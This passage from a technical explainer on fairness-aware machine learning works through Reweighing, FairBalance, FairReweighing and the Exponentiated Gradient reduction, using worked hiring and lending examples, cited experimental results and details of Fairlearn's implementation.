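| Reweighing | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 2 | 60% | 60% |
| FairBalance | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |

Weighting by label alone slightly widens the gap here, from 40 to 42 points. Weighting by group alone can't change it, because everyone in a group gets the same weight. Reweighing gives each combination of label and group its own weight, so two labels and two groups need four. A reader can identify the method in a paper or codebase by counting the different weights.

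Yu and colleagues show that a logistic regression can satisfy equalized odds only if the weighted ratio of positives to negatives is the same in every group, assuming the model can fit each group separately. Reweighing meets this condition. Their method, FairBalance, also makes the ratio 1:1, so the average score of the positives and the average score of the negatives add up to 1 in every group. If women who repay get lower average scores than men who repay, women who default must then get higher average scores than men who default, by the same amount. FairBalance therefore prevents the model from favouring one group overall, but does not guarantee equalized odds.

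They tested this on Census Income with four groups, formed by crossing sex and race. For each group they averaged the true and false positive rates, then took the largest difference between any two groups. This difference was 0.14 without weights, 0.08 with reweighing and 0.03 with FairBalance. Accuracy was 85%, 84% and 81%, respectively. FairBalance's larger loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because it trains on data in which half the people have a high income, while the true share is about a quarter.

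### Why balanced data can give unbalanced predictions

The proof above covers the labels in the weighted training data but not the predictions, which reweighing can leave unchanged. For example, suppose a dataset has 100 men and 100 women, and a single yes/no feature X. 60 of the men and 30 of the women have positive labels. Among people with positive labels, 90% of the men and 70% of the women have X = 1. Among people with negative labels, 30% of the men and 10% of the women have X = 1.

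| | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, X = 1, positive | 54 | 0.75 | 40.5 |
| Men, X = 1, negative | 12 | 1.375 | 16.5 |
| Men, X = 0, positive | 6 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Men, X = 0, negative | 28 | 1.375 | 38.5 |
| Women, X = 1, positive | 21 | 1.5 | 31.5 |
| Women, X = 1, negative | 7 | 0.786 | 5.5 |
| Women, X = 0, positive | 9 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Women, X = 0, negative | 63 | 0.786 | 49.5 |

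Before weighting, most people of either sex with X = 1 are positives, and most with X = 0 are negatives, so the most accurate rule is to accept everyone with X = 1 and no one else. The weighted totals lead to the same rule, even if sex is an input to the classifier. This rule accepts 66 of the 100 men and 28 of the 100 women, so the parity gap is 38 points with or without reweighing.

The 38-point gap has two causes. One is that X depends on sex even among people with the same label, with men 20 points more likely than women to have X = 1. On the weighted data, where 45% of each sex is positive, the rule still accepts 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 57% of men but only 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 37% of women, which accounts for 20 of the 38 points.

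The other 18 points arise because the training data are weighted but the applicants the classifier is used on are not. Among real applicants, 60% of men and 30% of women are positive, so any rule that predicts the label well will accept more men. Suppose X were equally informative for both sexes, with X = 1 for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. The rule would then accept equal shares of both sexes in the weighted data, but 56% of men and 38% of women among real applicants. Liang and colleagues state the assumption that would rule out this gap, which is that the training and test data have the same share of positive labels in each group. Reweighing breaks this assumption when the groups' positive rates differ.

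In this second version of the example, the classifier satisfies equalized odds despite the parity gap. Xi and Yu (2025) prove a more general result in *FairReweighing*: if the features are independent of group among people with the same label, a model trained with these weights satisfies equalized odds on its training data. This is because, after weighting, the protected attribute no longer helps predict the label, so the model gains nothing from using it. But the condition is so strong that a classifier that does not use the protected attribute satisfies equalized odds even without the weights.

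Schrouff and colleagues tested the condition with images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or larger than 5, and the colour of some noise at the top of the image was the attribute. When colour and label were strongly associated in the training data, the network's equalized-odds disparity was 0.54. Joint balancing reduced it to 0.02. They then made the colour depend on both the digit and the attribute, so that it carried information about the two together. After the same balancing, the disparity was 0.55. They also trained a network to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with perceived gender as the attribute. Balancing reduced the disparity there from 0.24 to 0.13. They mostly balanced by discarding examples instead of weighting them, but expect similar results for weights.

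When features are more detailed than a single yes or no, some people lie close to the decision threshold, and weighting does change their predictions. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, using 3,000 simulated datasets. One group had an event rate of 10% and the other 7% or 13.5%, and the model could use group membership. With logistic regression, reweighing reduced the gap in selection rates from 3.8 to 1.7 percentage points when the second group's event rate was 7%, and from 4.1 to 2.1 when it was 13.5%.

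The weight formula explains why about half of the gap remained. Ionescu and colleagues show that reweighing shifts a group's log-odds by the difference between the overall log-odds of the event and the group's own. Rates of 13.5% and 10% differ by 0.34 in log-odds, so the weights bring the two groups 0.34 closer together. But in the simulation, belonging to the group with the higher rate added 0.7 to a person's log-odds. The difference between the groups' average rates understates this effect because most people have probabilities near 0 or 1, which the extra 0.7 hardly changes. The larger group also shifts less, because the overall rate is closer to its own. The group with the higher rate moved by 0.26 when it made up a fifth of the data but by only 0.07 when it made up four fifths.

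Some learners hardly respond to weights. A large neural network may classify every training example correctly, so its weighted error is zero whatever the weights are. Schrouff and colleagues cite work in which reweighting did worse than other forms of balancing for such models.

Balancing can also create a new dependence between sex and qualification. In the earlier hiring example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified, but 30 of the qualified women have negative labels. Reweighing gives positive women a weight of 1.75 and negative women 0.81, while positive men get 0.7 and negative men 1.3. In the weighted data, qualified people make up 59% of the women but only 35% of the men. A demographic parity constraint measured on the weighted data would therefore penalise the rule that accepts exactly the qualified applicants. Schrouff and colleagues found such interference in an experiment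 with product reviews, where a penalty that worked on the original data worked less well after balancing.

In the same example, the correction that Blum and Stangl analysed gives extra weight only to women with positive labels, which raises the women's positive rate to the men's 50%. Reweighing instead moves both groups to the overall rate of 35%. If some women are wrongly labelled negative but the men's labels are correct, reweighing therefore makes the classifier too strict with men whose qualifications are uncertain.

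### Small cells and several protected attributes

The total weight of a combination does not depend on how many examples it contains. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, that the overall hiring rate is 30%, and that two members of the minority were hired. Those two must represent 50 × 0.3 = 15 people, so each has a weight of 7.5. With a third hire, each weight would have been about 5. What the classifier learns about successful minority applicants then depends on two people, and it can mistake any peculiarity they share for a qualification. In the example of ten applicants, the one rejected man carries half of the weight of all rejections. He is a non-native university graduate who applied for a job in healthcare, and a decision tree could easily treat any of these features as a reason to reject.

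If no training example has a particular combination of group and label, the formula divides by zero, and the code in AIF360 does not check for this. If a group has no positive examples, no weights can raise its positive rate above zero. Its negatives would still get their usual weight, which is then below 1, so the group would also count for less in training.

Reweighing for one protected attribute at a time can miss disparities between combinations of attributes. Suppose four groups are the same size, and an employer hired 60% each of white men and Black women but 40% each of Black men and white women. The hiring rate is 50% for each sex and each race, so reweighing for either attribute alone gives every example a weight of 1. The usual solution is to treat every combination as its own group, as Yu and colleagues do. Making the label independent of the combinations also makes it independent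 of each attribute. However, splitting the data by several attributes makes small cells more likely.

Saini and colleagues give the number of weights as 2 to the power of k + 1 for k binary attributes, so each additional attribute doubles it. Five attributes need 64 weights, so 1,000 training examples leave fewer than 16 per cell on average and far fewer in the rarest. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) considers this approach inadequate for that reason. A user can merge rare combinations or smooth the counts, for example by adding a few imaginary examples to each cell. Both options make the weights more stable but give up exact independence.

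### Refined weights, searched weights and regression

Liang and colleagues developed refined reweighing to deal with proxies. Its weights depend on the other features as well as on group and label. For each combination of group and label, the total weight stays the same as in ordinary reweighing, but a linear program distributes it among people with different features. The program minimises the sum of two terms. The first measures how much the weighted share of each label differs between groups among people with the same features. The second measures how far the weights depart from the ordinary ones, multiplied by a parameter λ that the user chooses. A large λ gives ordinary reweighing.

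In COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, ordinary reweighing gives every African-American defendant who did not reoffend a weight of 1.13. With λ = 0.5, refined reweighing raises this weight to 2.40 for those aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and more than three earlier offences, but leaves it at 1.13 for otherwise similar defendants with one to three earlier offences.

A small λ can destroy the information in the features. In the example with the single feature X, the weights that minimise the first term alone make every combination of sex and X exactly 45% positive. X then predicts nothing, and the trained classifier rejects everyone. In tests on real data, Liang and colleagues found that refined reweighing did slightly better than ordinary reweighing on COMPAS and clearly better on a version of Census Income with only categorical features. With numerical features, many combinations became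 so rare that the weights were too sensitive to them, and accuracy fell more than with methods that alter the data.

Saini and colleagues kept one weight per combination of group and label but searched for better values. Their genetic algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, trains a random forest with each, then recombines and alters the sets that give the best trade-offs between predictive performance and fairness. It tries 1,000 sets over 50 generations. They compared the results on 11 datasets using a score that rewards both performance and fairness. With demographic parity as the fairness measure, the formula's weights scored 0.05 higher than equal weights, but the 95% interval ran from −0.04 to 0.14, so the difference could be due to chance. The searched weights scored higher than both. The score also rewards a wide choice of trade-offs, which favours a search over a formula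 that gives only one set of weights, but this does not explain why the formula did not clearly outperform equal weights.

Xi and Yu extended reweighing to regression, where the outcome is a number such as a crime rate or a grade average. Each value may occur only once in the training data, so counting combinations of attribute and outcome is not useful. Their method, FairReweighing, replaces the three frequencies in the formula with estimated densities, which measure how many examples lie near a given value. One version counts the neighbours within a fixed radius, and the other places a small bell curve on every example and adds the curves. Both also work when the protected attribute is a number, such as age. In their tests with a binary attribute and a binary label, the weights gave the same results as ordinary reweighing.

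The goal was separation, the general form of equalized odds, which requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute among cases with the same true outcome. One measure is a ratio that equals 1 when separation holds. The table shows averages over 20 random splits for linear regression and the neighbour-counting version.

| Task and attribute | Separation ratio before | Separation ratio after | Mean squared error before | Mean squared error after |
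|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades of law students, by race | 1.24 | 1.03 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Crime rates of US communities, by whether a community is predominantly white | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.020 | 0.024 |

FairReweighing came closer to separation than three earlier methods for fair regression on both datasets, although none of those methods was designed for separation. It also handled three numerical attributes at once in the crime data: the percentages of Black, white and Asian residents. The measure of dependence fell from 0.20 to 0.05 for the Black percentage and from 0.27 to 0.05 for the white percentage, and stayed at 0.002 for the Asian percentage. The model explained 53% of the variation in crime rates, down from 64%. Some disparity remained in every test, which Xi and Yu attribute to differences between training and test data. Their guarantee also requires the features to be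 independent of the protected attribute among cases with the same outcome, which is unlikely in census data on communities.

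## How Exponentiated Gradient trains under a fairness constraint

Reweighing sets its weights before training, so it doesn't correct any gap that remains in the predictions. Exponentiated Gradient adjusts its weights between training runs to find the most accurate classifier that meets the fairness constraint within the slack ε. Agarwal and colleagues rewrote this constrained problem as a two-player game, which made it possible to solve with ordinary weighted training.

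### Fairness measures as linear constraints

The method accepts any fairness measure that fits the form

Mμ(h) ≤ c.

Here h is a classifier and μ(h) is a list of averages of its predictions. M holds fixed coefficients that combine the averages, and c holds the limits. For demographic parity, the averages are the selection rates of men, of women and of everyone. This gives four constraints:

μ_men − μ_all ≤ ε

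μ_all − μ_men ≤ ε

μ_women − μ_all ≤ ε

μ_all − μ_women ≤ ε.

The first row of M is (1, 0, −1) when the averages are listed in the order men, women, all. Each group needs two rows because its rate can be too high or too low. The lender's classifier from the first section approves 60% of men, 36% of women and 48% of all applicants. If ε is 0.05, the classifier exceeds the first and last limits by 7 percentage points each.

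Equalized odds applies the same four constraints separately to people with positive labels and to people with negative labels, which makes eight. The lender approves 72% of everyone who repaid and 24% of everyone who defaulted. The men's rates are 8 and 6 points above these overall rates, and the women's are 12 and 4 points below. With a slack of 0.05, or 5 points, the classifier breaks three of the eight constraints. Equal opportunity keeps only the four constraints for people with positive labels.

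The set of people in each average must not depend on the classifier. "All women" and "all women who repaid" meet this condition, but "all women whom the classifier approves" does not. This rules out calibration and predictive parity, which requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in every group. When a lender combines classifiers, the combined share is not necessarily the average of their separate shares. Of 100 women, for example, one classifier approves 36, of whom 24 repay (66.7%), and another approves 46, of whom 28 repay (60.9%). If the lender picks one of the two at random with equal probability for each applicant, it approves 41 women on average, of whom 26 repay. That is 63.4%, but the midpoint of the two shares is 63.8%. The selection rate does average correctly, since 41% is halfway between 36% and 46%.

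### Why the method mixes classifiers

A base learner chooses from a family of classifiers, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and the family may not include one whose parity gap exactly equals the user's limit. For example, the lender's first classifier has an error of 26% and a parity gap of 24 points, and the second has an error of 27% and a gap of 14 points. If the lender limits the gap to 20 points and has only these two classifiers, it must use the second and give up more accuracy than the limit requires.

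A randomised classifier Q fills the space between them. It assigns a probability Q(h) to each classifier h and draws one for every prediction. Its expected error and its averages are then weighted sums:

err(Q) = Σ Q(h)·err(h) and μ(Q) = Σ Q(h)·μ(h).

If the lender uses the first classifier with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, the gap is 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 14 = 20 points and the error is 26.4%.

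Both the error and the constraints are now linear in the probabilities, so finding the best mixture is a linear program. With two groups and demographic parity, some best mixture contains at most two classifiers. There are too many possible trees or logistic regressions to list, so the method has to find the useful ones by training them.

### Prices for violated constraints

Write γ_k(Q) for the left-hand side of constraint k and ε_k for its limit. Agarwal and colleagues combine error and constraints in one expression, the Lagrangian:

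L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λ_k·(γ_k(Q) − ε_k).

Each multiplier λ_k is zero or positive and sets the penalty for exceeding limit k. One player, the learner, chooses Q to make L small, while the other chooses the multipliers to make L large. If Q exceeds a limit, the second player can raise that limit's multiplier, so the learner does best to respect the limits. To keep the problem manageable, Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at B.

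Because L is linear in both Q and λ, the game has an equilibrium, or saddle point, at which neither player can gain by changing its choice. In the lender's case, suppose "men too high" and "women too low" each have the multiplier λ. Because the groups are equally large, the learner minimizes its error plus λ times the parity gap, apart from a constant. This sum is 0.26 + 0.24λ for the first classifier and 0.27 + 0.14λ for the second. The first classifier has the lower sum when λ is below 0.1, and the second does when λ is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, both classifiers and any mixture of them have the same sum, and the 60/40 mixture meets the limit exactly. The equilibrium λ is also the rate at which the error rises as the limit tightens, so narrowing the gap by one more point would raise the error by 0.1 points.

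### The algorithm, step by step

Freund and Schapire showed in 1996 that two players can approach such an equilibrium by playing repeatedly, with one adjusting its choices gradually and the other giving its best response each time. The average of their choices converges to the saddle point. Agarwal and colleagues make the gradual adjustments with the exponentiated gradient rule that Kivinen and Warmuth published in 1997, which gives the method its name.

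The user supplies the training data, the constraints and their slacks, the cap B, a tolerance ν and a learning rate η (a different quantity from the label noise η in Blum and Stangl's model). Every constraint has a running score θ_k, which starts at 0. Each round t then has six steps:

1. Set the multipliers to λ_k = B·exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_j)), where the sum covers all constraints. The 1 in the denominator allows the total price to stay below B.
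2. Convert the multipliers into example weights and labels, and train a classifier h_t on them.
3. Form the mixture Q̂, in which each of the t classifiers so far has probability 1/t, and the average λ̂ of the multipliers so far.
4. Calculate how much each player could still gain. For the price-setter, the best response to Q̂ is a price of zero everywhere if Q̂ meets all limits, and otherwise the full price B on the most violated one. For the learner, it is a classifier trained against λ̂. The larger of the two possible gains is the stopping gap ν_t.
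5. If ν_t is at most ν, stop and return Q̂.
6. Otherwise add η·(γ_k(h_t) − ε_k) to each θ_k and begin the next round.

The last step raises the score of every limit that the newest classifier exceeds and lowers the other scores. Because the multipliers depend on exp(θ_k), repeated violations of a limit raise its multiplier by a roughly constant percentage per round while the other multipliers are small.

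### From prices to weights and labels

In step 2, the learner has to minimise L for fixed multipliers. L is a sum over the training examples, so each example has one cost for predicting 0 and another for predicting 1. For demographic parity these are

C⁰ = 1 if the label is 1, and 0 otherwise

C¹ = (1 if the label is 0, and 0 otherwise) + δ_a,

with the group adjustment

δ_a = λ_a/p_a − Σ λ_b.

Here p_a is group a's share of the training data, and the sum covers all groups. The net multiplier λ_a is the multiplier for "group a is too high" minus the multiplier for "group a is too low", so it can be negative. Fairlearn calculates its costs with the same formula.

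Dividing by p_a accounts for how much one person changes a group's selection rate. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the data, and the net multipliers are −0.1 for the minority and +0.1 for the majority. The penalty for accepting a minority applicant then falls by 0.1/0.05 = 2, while the penalty for accepting a majority applicant rises by only 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.105.

Ordinary learners take labels and weights as input, so the algorithm converts each example's two costs into a label and a weight. The new label is 1 if C⁰ ≥ C¹ and 0 otherwise, and the weight is |C⁰ − C¹|. The conversion doesn't change which classifier is best, because every prediction incurs at least the smaller of the two costs, and predicting the opposite of the new label adds exactly the weight. Fairlearn's user guide *Mitigation* calls the resulting values signed weights, whose sign determines the training label and whose size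 determines the weight.

For equalized odds, the adjustment depends on the label as well as the group:

δ_(a,y) = λ_(a,y)/p_(a,y) − Σ λ_(b,y)/p_y,

where p_(a,y) is the share of the data in group a with label y, and p_y is the share with label y. A price on unequal true positive rates changes only the costs of people with positive labels. Among the lender's 200 borrowers, 60 men and 40 women repaid, so p is 0.3 and 0.2. With net multipliers of +0.1 and −0.1, the men who repaid get a weight of 1 − 0.1/0.3 = 0.67 and the women who repaid get 1 + 0.1/0.2 = 1.5. Everyone who defaulted keeps a weight of 1.

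### A round with the ten applicants

The ten applicants from the previous section are five men, four of whom got the job, and five women, two of whom did. Suppose no two have the same features, so the base learner can reproduce any set of labels. Let ε = 0.01, B = 100 and η = 0.02, the defaults in Fairlearn's implementation, *exponentiated_gradient.py*.

All scores start at 0, so all four constraints begin with a multiplier of 100/5 = 20. The multipliers on "too high" and "too low" cancel out, so the first round is ordinary training. The classifier reproduces the labels and accepts 80% of the men, 40% of the women and 60% overall. It exceeds two of the limits by 0.19 and stays 0.21 below the other two. After the update, the net multipliers are +0.16 for men and −0.16 for women. The second round returns the same classifier, so the net multipliers reach ±0.32 in the third round. Rounded to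 ±0.3, as in the table, they give group adjustments of ±0.3/0.5, which is +0.6 for men and −0.6 for women.

| | Number | Cost of rejecting, C⁰ | Cost of accepting, C¹ | Weight | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Women, hired | 2 | 1 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The weights have changed but the labels have not, so a learner that can fit every label returns the first classifier again. The multipliers continue to rise, to ±0.48 and then ±0.64. Once they pass 0.5, the penalty for accepting a hired man is above 1 and the penalty for accepting a rejected woman is below 0, so the training labels of both flip. In the fifth round, all five women are labeled 1 and all five men are labeled 0, so the learner accepts every woman and no man. The parity gap goes from +40 to −100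 points, and the update begins to lower the multipliers.

Each classifier is far from parity, but a mixture of them satisfies it. If an employer uses the first with probability 5/7 and the second with probability 2/7, it accepts 57% of each sex. The first classifier makes no errors and the second makes seven in ten, so the expected error is 2/7 × 70% = 20%. Kamiran and Calders's theorem for perfect classifiers gives the same minimum, 0.5 × 40 = 20 points. A single classifier that hired two of the three rejected women would also have a 20% error and equal selection rates, and would treat each applicant the same way every time. The algorithm does not search for it because, at the equilibrium penalty on disparity, the sum of error and penalty is the same for all three classifiers.

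Real features rarely identify each person's label, so predictions usually change more gradually. With equal groups and net multipliers of ±λ, an exact learner accepts an applicant with features x if

P(positive label | x) > 0.5 + λ·(2·P(man | x) − 1).

When λ is 0.3, the threshold is 80% for someone whose features clearly indicate a man, 20% for someone whose features clearly indicate a woman, and 50% if they indicate neither. At λ = 0.5, where the labels flipped above, the first threshold reaches 100% and the second 0%. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this rule, which builds on Menon and Williamson's work. The threshold depends on how much the probability of belonging to a group, given the features, differs from a reference value.

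### Changes in Fairlearn's code

Averaging all classifiers equally converges slowly. After five rounds with the ten applicants, the plain average contains the first classifier four times and the second once, so its parity gap is still 12 points. From the second round onwards, Fairlearn also solves a linear program to weight the classifiers trained so far. It keeps the resulting mixture or the plain average, whichever has the smaller stopping gap. In the example, the linear program can find the best mixture as soon as the fifth round produces the second classifier.

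The code sets B to 1/ε and lowers the learning rate if the gap is not shrinking fast enough. By default it stops after at most 50 rounds and returns the mixture with the smallest gap found, even if that gap is above the tolerance. For each prediction, it draws a classifier from the mixture according to the probabilities, so the same applicant can get different answers if the prediction is repeated.

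### What the theorems guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the stopping gap after t rounds satisfies

ν_t ≤ B·log(K + 1)/(η·t) + η·ρ²·B,

where K is the number of constraints and ρ is the largest amount by which any classifier can miss a limit, in either direction. The first term shrinks with more rounds. The second depends on the learning rate, so a smaller rate gives a more precise result but takes longer.

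The proof uses two facts. First, each classifier minimizes the Lagrangian for its round's multipliers, so no other mixture of classifiers would have achieved a lower average Lagrangian against those multipliers. Second, the update rule ensures that no fixed set of multipliers would have produced a much higher average Lagrangian than the multipliers actually used. The averaged classifiers and averaged multipliers are therefore close to a saddle point.

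With the right learning rate, Exponentiated Gradient reaches the tolerance ν within 4ρ²B²·log(K + 1)/ν² rounds. For demographic parity with two groups, K is 4 and ρ is at most 2. With ρ = 2, B = 100 and ν = 0.01, the bound is about 2.6 billion rounds, which is little help in judging a run that stops after 50. The theorems on accuracy and fairness are more useful because they apply to any mixture with a small enough stopping gap, however few rounds it took.

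On the training data, such a mixture has an error at most 2ν above that of the best mixture within the limits. It exceeds no limit by more than (1 + 2ν)/B, provided some mixture satisfies them all. Fairlearn sets B = 1/ε, so the deviation can be slightly more than 2ε, or twice the slack that the user set. This is a worst case, because B restricts the Lagrange multipliers only if the equilibrium requires their total to be higher than B, and for the ten applicants a total of 1 is enough.

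For new people from the same population, Agarwal and colleagues add terms for sampling error. With n training examples, the extra error is of order 1/√n for most families of classifiers. The extra disparity depends mainly on the smallest group, or for equalized odds on the smallest combination of group and label. These bounds are also loose. They require the slack to allow for sampling error in each average, and one part of that allowance is

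2/√m + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)),

where m is the number of people in the average and δ is a small probability of failure. For 1,000 people and δ = 0.05 this already comes to 0.106, before any allowance for the complexity of the classifier family. The theorem shows how the disparity shrinks as a group grows, but a user who wants to know the disparity on new people has to measure it on separate data.

### The exact base learner

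All these guarantees assume that the base learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in every round. Most learners are not guaranteed to do this. Logistic regression, for example, minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) proves a version of the convergence theorem for learners that come within τ of the optimum. The bound on the gap then includes τ, which does not shrink with more rounds.

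An inexact learner also makes the stopping gap unreliable. To calculate the gap, the algorithm trains a classifier against the average Lagrange multipliers and treats that classifier's penalized error as the lowest possible. If the learner misses a better classifier, the calculated gap is too small, and the algorithm can stop too early.

One theoretical question is when minimising a surrogate loss leads to the right decisions. Song and colleagues study methods that add a fairness penalty to the training objective and replace both the error and the penalty with surrogates. They prove that the answer depends on the two surrogates jointly, so checking each one separately is not enough. Exponentiated Gradient avoids this interaction by expressing the fairness terms as weights and labels, so the learner minimises a single ordinary loss. With logistic loss, unlimited data and a completely flexible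 model, the learner would accept a person exactly when accepting gives a lower expected weighted error than rejecting. But logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary through the features. The boundary with the lowest logistic loss may not have the lowest weighted error, and the theorems do not limit the difference.

### Grid search for a single classifier

Agarwal and colleagues offer grid search as an alternative for users who do not want random decisions. At the saddle point, every classifier in the mixture is a best response to the same multipliers, so training once with those multipliers would produce one of the classifiers. Because these values are not known in advance, grid search tries many, trains a classifier for each, and lets the user select the one with the best combination of accuracy and fairness.

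For two groups and demographic parity, the group adjustments always satisfy

p_a·δ_a + p_b·δ_b = 0,

so choosing one determines the other and the grid has a single dimension. Equalized odds needs two dimensions, one per label. Four groups need three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. With ten values per dimension, these four cases take 10, 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 training runs.

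Grid search can fail to find a classifier within the limit, even with a very fine grid. For the ten applicants, it returns the classifier with a gap of +40 points for every multiplier below 0.5 and the one with a gap of −100 points for every multiplier above 0.5. In the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but its test results were very close to those of Exponentiated Gradient.

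Grid search is also more practical for large neural networks. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *FIFA* that Exponentiated Gradient has to store all its intermediate models to make predictions. They used grid search to train a network to detect blond hair in celebrity photographs, with equalized odds across gender as the constraint and a slack of 0.01. Their best model had a disparity of 6.7% on the training images but 20.3% on the test images. When they ran Exponentiated Gradient with logistic regression on Census Income, the disparity was about 6.8% in training and 6.7% in testing.

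A network that fits its training images almost perfectly has nearly equal training error rates for every group, even if its error rates on new images differ between groups. Deng and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that the network had to classify examples from rare combinations of group and label by a wider margin. This reduced the test disparity to 2.8%. They chose the settings by performance on the test set, so the results for both versions are probably better than they would be on new images.

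### Several classes and constraints at once

The original method handles two outcomes, and users normally apply it with one fairness measure. In March 2026, Boubekraoui and colleagues published Generalised Exponentiated Gradient, which allows more than two outcomes and can enforce demographic parity and equalized odds at the same time.

With several classes, such as low, medium and high exam scores, there may be no single favourable outcome. The multi-class version of demographic parity therefore requires each class to be predicted at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds requires the same among people with the same true class. With two groups and three classes, demographic parity needs 12 constraints, equalized odds needs 36, and both together need 48. The game and the multiplier update remain the same.

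With more than two classes, the conversion into weights and labels has to change. Each example gets one value per class, which combines the prediction error with the fairness penalties. The class with the highest value becomes the training label, provided that value is positive, and the largest absolute value becomes the weight. This reduces to the original rule when there are only two classes. When there are more, a single weight penalizes every wrong class equally, even though the fairness penalties may make some mistakes much worse than others. The convergence theorem assumes that the learner comes close to solving the full problem, which this conversion does not ensure.

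Boubekraoui and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets with three to five classes, using logistic regression and ten-fold cross-validation. The table gives their results for the demographic parity constraint. The gap is the largest difference they report between the two groups for any predicted class.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
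|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive use | Religion | 11.7 points | 7.5 points | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Crime rates of communities | Race | 38.2 points | 19.3 points | 47.4% | 34.3% |
| Drug use | Race | 21.3 points | 8.2 points | 68.7% | 68.2% |
| Law school admission | Gender | 8.3 points | 1.8 points | 66.6% | 67.3% |
| Obesity | Age | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 66.8% | 68.7% |
| Parkinson's disease | Age | 21.4 points | 5.3 points | 47.3% | 48.0% |
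| Wine quality | Type of wine | 11.5 points | 5.7 points | 45.4% | 45.9% |

The gap narrowed on six of the seven datasets, usually with little loss of accuracy. The only large loss was 13 points, on the crime data. Accuracy rose slightly on five datasets. A constraint cannot lower the smallest possible training error, so these increases either are due to chance or suggest that ordinary logistic regression had not found the most accurate classifier. The wine data test the algorithm but contain no information about people.

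The combined constraint can be compared with the original method when there are two classes, as in these results for Census Income. The middle column gives the largest difference between men and women in the share of a true class that the model classifies correctly.

| Constraint | Parity gap | Difference in correct classifications | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 points | 14.0 points | 83.6% |
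| Demographic parity | 1.8 points | 26.9 points | 81.7% |
| Equalized odds | 9.5 points | 4.2 points | 82.2% |
| Both | 7.7 points | 11.9 points | 82.9% |

Enforcing demographic parity alone almost doubled the difference in correct classifications. The combined constraint reduced both disparities, but it reduced the difference in correct classifications only slightly. The two measures conflict here because high incomes are more common among men, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become empty when constraints contradict each other. The combined model had the highest accuracy of the three constrained models. Adding constraints cannot make the best solution more accurate on the training data, so the combined model probably enforced its limits less strictly than the other two. It trained in about 6 seconds, compared with 10 for either single constraint and 2 for plain logistic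 regression.

Boubekraoui and colleagues found that the best method depended on the base learner. They compared their Generalised Exponentiated Gradient with DEMV, which extends Kamiran and Calders's sampling to several classes. They counted how often each method's result lay on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method was at least as good in both predictive performance and fairness and better in one of them. DEMV was on the frontier more often with random forests, while Generalised Exponentiated Gradient was there more often with XGBoost, a form of boosted trees. They suggest that boosting can respond to small changes in the weights, whereas the discrete splits of a random forest turn them into noise, but they did not test this explanation.

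## How the weights of the two methods are related

Exponentiated Gradient can produce the same weights as Reweighing under an equalized odds constraint. Agarwal and colleagues point this out in a footnote about grid search, which uses the same costs. In the example of the ten applicants, Exponentiated Gradient adds an adjustment δ to the cost of accepting each applicant, so a hired applicant has a weight of 1 − δ and a rejected one a weight of 1 + δ, as long as these are positive. To reproduce a reweighing weight W, δ must be 1 − W for hired applicants and W − 1 for rejected ones.

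| | Share of the data, p | Reweighing weight, W | Adjustment, δ | p × δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Women, hired | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Men, rejected | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Women, rejected | 0.3 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.1 |

Under equalized odds, p × δ must add up to zero within each label. Reweighing meets this condition on any dataset because it does not change the total weight of either label. In this example, the increase for one group cancels the decrease for the other, since 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 0.5 among the hired and 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.3 × 0.33 among the rejected.

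The last column also gives the net multipliers, which are +0.1 for men and −0.1 for women under both labels. They equal the covariance between sex and hiring: 40% of the applicants are hired men, while independence would give 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Training on the reweighed applicants therefore minimises

error + 0.1 × (gap in true positive rates + gap in false positive rates),

where each gap is the men's rate minus the women's. In other datasets, the covariance takes the place of 0.1.

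### Why the match is with equalized odds

Kamiran and Calders designed reweighing for demographic parity, but a demographic parity constraint cannot generally produce its weights. Accepting a woman raises the women's selection rate by the same amount whether her label is positive or negative, so the constraint's adjustment can depend only on her group. The two weights within a group, one for each label, are therefore 1 − δ and 1 + δ, which add up to 2. Reweighing's weights add up to 2.75 for the men and 2.17 for the women. Multiplying all the weights by the same number, which would not affect training, cannot make both sums equal 2.

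As an exception, the two methods can produce proportional weights when two groups are the same size and half of all labels are positive, as in the lender's data. Reweighing's weights for that data, multiplied by 0.96, are 0.8 for men who repaid and women who defaulted, and 1.2 for men who defaulted and women who repaid. A demographic parity constraint produces these same scaled weights with adjustments of +0.2 for men and −0.2 for women.

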